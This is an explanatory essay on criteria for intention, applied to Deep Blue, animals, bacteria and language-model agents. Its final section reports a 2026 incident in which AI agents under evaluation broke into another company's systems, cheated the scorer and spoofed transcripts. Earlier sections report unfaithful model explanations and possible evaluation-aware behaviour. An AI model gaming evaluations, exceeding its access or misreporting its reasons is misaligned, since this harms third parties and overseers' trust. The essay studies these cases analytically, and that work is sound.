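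One example is the CoinRun agent that learned to run to the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not enough to explain why it ran there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route when the coin moved, which suggests that it intended to get the coin.

Animal psychologists have used a similar test for decades. This test makes a reward available without any work, whereas devaluation makes the reward worthless to the animal. In 1980, Lynn Hammond trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water. The rats pressed much less once they were given water just as often when they did not press. But Glen Jensen had reported in 1963 that many rats kept pressing for food even with a dish of the same pellets in the cage, and that rats with more practice did so more. These rats may have pressed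 out of habit, or they may have got something from pressing besides food.

*E. coli* fails the test because it keeps swimming even when it does not need to swim to reach an attractant. In water where the attractant is plentiful everywhere, the cell meets the same amount whatever it does, but it stops tumbling only briefly and then swims as usual. An experimenter who counted any change in behaviour as evidence of intention could still be misled by this pause. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more suitable the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

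### Commitment

Bratman thought that a belief and a desire were not enough for an intention, because intentions also organize what people do later. Suppose a player decides in March to use a new opening in a match in May. According to the theory he published in 1987, her decision affects her in three ways:

- It gives her problems to solve, such as which variations to study and when. Her intention guides her choice of means.
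- It rules out options that conflict with it. She may turn down a holiday in April even though she would enjoy it, because she needs that time to prepare.
- It resists reconsideration. She does not ask herself every morning which opening to play, although she may think again if she finds a flaw in it.

Desires do not reliably have these effects. She may want both the holiday and the new opening without having to reconcile them, but she cannot sensibly intend both once she knows they conflict.

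Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque made part of this theory precise in "Intention Is Choice with Commitment" (1990). They defined a persistent goal by three conditions:

1. The agent believes that the goal has not yet come about.
2. It wants the goal to come about later.
3. It will not give up the goal until it believes that it has achieved it or that it never can.

To intend an action, then, is to have a persistent goal of doing it and of believing just beforehand that one is about to do it. The belief requirement excludes people who do what they wanted by accident.

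Cohen and Levesque began with a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, and Willie agrees but then decides to do something else. The manufacturer makes Willie more committed, and it then brings a beer even though the owner has changed his mind. After another repair, Willie fetches the last bottle and smashes it on the way, which makes its goal impossible and so ends the commitment. Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal deals with the first failure. They deal with the second by letting an agent drop a goal when the reason for having it disappears, and with the third by holding that an agent that still has a goal cannot consistently choose to make it impossible.

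Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that this theory cannot represent how much an agent values different outcomes, or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The theory is therefore better at describing how long an agent keeps a goal than at identifying which result of a single action was the agent's reason for acting.

### Whether Deep Blue's best line was a plan

Deep Blue's search produced a best line, which was a series of its own moves and the opponent's expected replies. If the line led to a forced checkmate, the search had also found an answer to every other reply. This looks very much like a plan, since it sets out steps towards a result and allows for what might go wrong.

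But Deep Blue did not use the line in the ways Bratman described. It played the first move, waited for the opponent and searched again. Chess programs often keep results from earlier searches to save time, but this does not commit them to following the earlier line. If another move scored slightly higher in the new search, Deep Blue would normally play it. It also did not rule out moves because they conflicted with the line. Alpha-beta pruning discarded moves only when they could not affect the choice.

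Human plans are also usually incomplete. A player may decide to attack the enemy king and work out how over the next ten moves. Deep Blue calculated exact moves, but it had no general aim, such as attacking the king, that constrained its later searches.

One could object that Deep Blue did not need plans. Bratman explained the value of plans partly by people's limited time for thinking and their need to coordinate their actions over time and with other people. An agent that could recalculate everything before each move would gain little from sticking to an old decision. On this view, Deep Blue lacked plans because it calculated so well, and it would be strange to treat that as a shortcoming.

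This explains why a machine might win without commitments, but does not show that it had them. Commitment can matter even for a strong player. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search, for example, sometimes failed to win because it switched from one checkmate to another. Deep Blue usually avoided this problem because, once it found a forced checkmate, its next search would normally find it again, one move closer.

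Unlike following a particular line, winning was a goal that Deep Blue's program served throughout the game, and nothing could make it pursue another. If a score counts as a desire, this roughly meets Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal, which does not require competing goals. It does not meet Bratman's stricter account, which requires resistance to reconsidering, because Deep Blue could not reconsider whether to win. Deep Blue's team made the clearest plans on its side, choosing openings for each game with the whole match in mind.

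### Answering the question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. In her best-known example, a man is pumping poisoned water into a house. Asked why, he can say that he is moving his arm to pump the water, and pumping the water to poison the people inside. The pump may also click in a steady rhythm. If he says that he had not noticed the clicking, or doesn't care about it, he is not making the rhythm intentionally.

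In Anscombe's example of a man pumping water, the clicking of the pump is an unintended side effect, like the applause for a queen sacrifice by a player who wants only to win. The causal test would usually give the same result as Anscombe's account in both cases, but she also considered the agent's knowledge. The man knows what he is doing because he is doing it for a reason, so he does not have to watch his arm to work out what its movement is for.

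Deep Blue could not answer any such question. Its engineers could have used the records of a search to find why one move had scored higher than another, but that would have been their explanation, based on observation. Anscombe did allow, however, that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, although it cannot express it. Her test may include the cat, and perhaps the rat, if it requires only that an action has a reason, but it excludes both if the agent must be able to give that reason.

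Language models can give reasons, but the reasons may be wrong. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models then chose the first option more often, even when it was wrong, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern. People make similar mistakes. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When the experimenters asked whether the position had influenced them, almost all denied it.

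When asked why it did something, an agent that acted for a reason can still answer wrongly, and it can also fluently give a reason it didn't have. For both people and language models, the answer is evidence to compare with what they do when the supposed reason is absent.

### Belief and language

Davidson set a much stricter standard in his 1982 article "Rational Animals". He started from an example by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat that runs towards an oak but at the last moment climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. Malcolm thought it natural to say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asked whether the dog also believes the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, if the oak is the oldest. He thought nothing about the dog could settle such questions, because a belief about a tree depends on many other beliefs, such as that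 trees grow and need soil.

He admitted that this was not decisive. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intending something, like wanting or hoping for it, requires having beliefs.
2. To have beliefs, a creature must understand that a belief can be false, so it needs the concept of belief.
3. To have this concept, it must grasp the difference between how things seem and how they are.
4. It can grasp this difference only by communicating with others about a world they share, which requires language.

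Davidson used surprise to explain the second step. Someone who believes he has a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised because he realizes his belief was false. A creature that merely changed its behaviour when things changed would not be surprised in this sense.

Deep Blue fits that description well, because it searched for longer when its best score fell but had no idea that it had been mistaken. The second step is still open to doubt, because it seems a creature can have a false belief without knowing that beliefs can be false. Infants who look for a toy in the wrong place appear to be wrong about where it is well before they can talk about mistakes. Davidson admitted that he could not prove the fourth step, and said only that he did not know how else a creature could arrive at the concept of objective truth.

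If Davidson was right, no infant or nonhuman animal intends anything. Most people would reject one of his premises before accepting that. It is also unclear whether language models could intend anything on his account. He thought that language requires speakers to respond to the same objects as well as to each other, and a program trained only on text does not obviously meet this requirement.

### Applying the criteria

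The table below applies these criteria to five cases, with the easier criteria first. The order is only rough, because someone who grabs a falling chess piece on impulse can say why she did it without having made any plan. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the kind of language-model agent included in the table. Such agents can use tools, revise their plans and keep working until they judge a task complete, but they usually act only after a request or some other outside event.

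| Criterion | Deep Blue | *E. coli* | Lever-pressing rat | Human player | Language-model agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on a desire and a belief, as List defines them | Yes | No | Yes, unless pressing is a habit | Yes | Probably, in some tasks |
| Acts because of the outcome, by the causal test | Yes, for a checkmate within its search | No | Often, before pressing becomes a habit | Yes | Sometimes, but results depend on wording |
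| Keeps a goal until it is achieved or impossible | Yes for winning, no for a line of play | No | Not shown | Often | Sometimes |
| Has a plan that guides means, rules out options and resists reconsideration | No | No | Not shown | Often | Partly, if it keeps and follows a written plan |
| Can say why it acted | No | No | No | Usually | Gives reasons, which may be wrong |
| Has language and the concept of belief | No | No | No | Yes | Disputed |

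Deep Blue does better than the rat on persistence but no better on language. The most important difference between Deep Blue and the human player is in planning. A player who intends to carry out an attack will look for ways to make it work, while Deep Blue searched for the best move each turn. The causal test cannot detect this difference when both choose the same sacrifice for the same checkmate.

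Ward and colleagues say their definition covers commitment because it applies to an agent's choice of a policy, which settles the agent's future decisions. But a policy can require an agent to reconsider everything at every step, as Deep Blue's program did, so an agent can settle in advance how it will choose without settling what it will do.

A written plan may give a language-model agent more of what Bratman required than Deep Blue had. If the agent records how it has decided to repair a program and then rejects a shortcut because it would conflict with that repair, the plan is ruling out options. A plan that the agent writes and then ignores does not do this. Researchers could test whether a plan affects what the agent does by changing one step between actions and seeing whether the agent's later choices change to fit.

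### Tests of intention for AI systems

Ward and colleagues tried their behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user mentioned a banana unprompted, it agreed and stopped hinting, but if the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. By the test, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple". In another trial, they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

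Another result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped once he already had the knowledge. But the added sentence also named the explosive. GPT-4 may have only then recognized what it was translating, or the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. To guarantee an outcome for a language model, a researcher usually has to add text to the prompt, and that text can affect the response in other ways.

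Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes a way to analyse intention after an autonomous system has caused harm. It compares what the system did with the best and worst it could have done. If P is the probability of the harmful event given the system's way of acting, the intention quotient is

(P − lowest possible P) / (highest possible P − lowest possible P)

Suppose a car had a 25 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian. The most careful driving would have reduced that chance to 5 per cent, and the most dangerous would have raised it to 85 per cent. The quotient is (25 − 5)/(85 − 5), or 0.25. If both kinds of driving would have led to nearly the same risk, the car had little control over the result, and its quotient is weak evidence.

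The quotient shows how far a system's behaviour favoured an event, but not why. A car that drives fast to save time could have a high quotient for collisions without aiming at any, just as Bob did not aim to destroy Alice's car. To tell whether the car was aiming at collisions, one would also have to ask whether it would still have driven fast if speed had saved no time.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader measure, the Functional Intentionality Test. By "intentionality" they mean something close to intending, not the philosopher's aboutness. An evaluator gives a system from 0 to 4 points for each of five features:

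- purpose, or behaviour organized around a stable objective;
- foresight of what its actions will lead to;
- volition, which means starting actions without a prompt;
- temporal commitment, or persistence over time and through interruptions;
- coherence between its means and its ends.

The average places the system at one of five levels. For example, an average from 2 up to 3 is level 2, and 3.6 or more is level 4, the highest. Chiappetta and Mahari want human oversight to increase with the level, and they suggest that designers can lower the level by limiting a system's memory, planning or freedom to start tasks. They estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts would score about 3. They have not yet tested the measure on real systems, and they warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation.

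Averaging the five scores can hide important differences between systems. In an invented example, Deep Blue might score 4 for purpose, foresight and coherence, and 0 for volition and temporal commitment, which averages 2.4. An assistant that persistently starts tasks of its own but foresees little might score 2 for purpose, 1 for foresight, 3 for coherence, 4 for volition and 2 for temporal commitment, which also averages 2.4. The five separate scores would be more useful than their average, and Chiappetta and Mahari do recommend different safeguards for different combinations.

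List considers the more basic question of whether AI systems have beliefs and goals at all. He argues that a system has free will if it acts on beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from and controls its actions through those beliefs and goals. He quotes Levinstein and Herrmann's view that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". A model that learns to predict text might develop accurate representations of the world because they improve its predictions. List cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that tracked places and dates.

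Evidence of this kind can show that a model represents something, and the experiments that altered a network's planned route show that a representation can control what a system does. But List's conditions do not include commitment, so a system could have free will by his standard without forming intentions in Bratman's sense. Experiments can test whether a system meets the requirements for terms such as "belief" or "intention", but they cannot settle how much those terms require.

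### Inferring a motive after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had been trying to do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

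Both motives would have given the agents a reason to break in, so the break-in alone does not show which one they had. Their other behavior is more informative. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports in a summary of the investigation that the agents had found a universal way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours. They then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept their cheats. If they had wanted only a way to produce answers, they should have stopped once they found one. This is close to the causal test, though nobody set it up as an experiment. A controlled version would give similar agents a full description of the scorer and test whether they still tried to break in.

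The agents' own words were less reliable evidence. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. It was also unclear whose motive it was, since about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and some 700 took part in the attack. Fourie describes Bratman's view that people share an intention when their individual plans fit together in the right way. To show that the agents shared an intention in this sense, investigators would need evidence of how each agent's plans depended on the others', as well as of what most of them were working towards.
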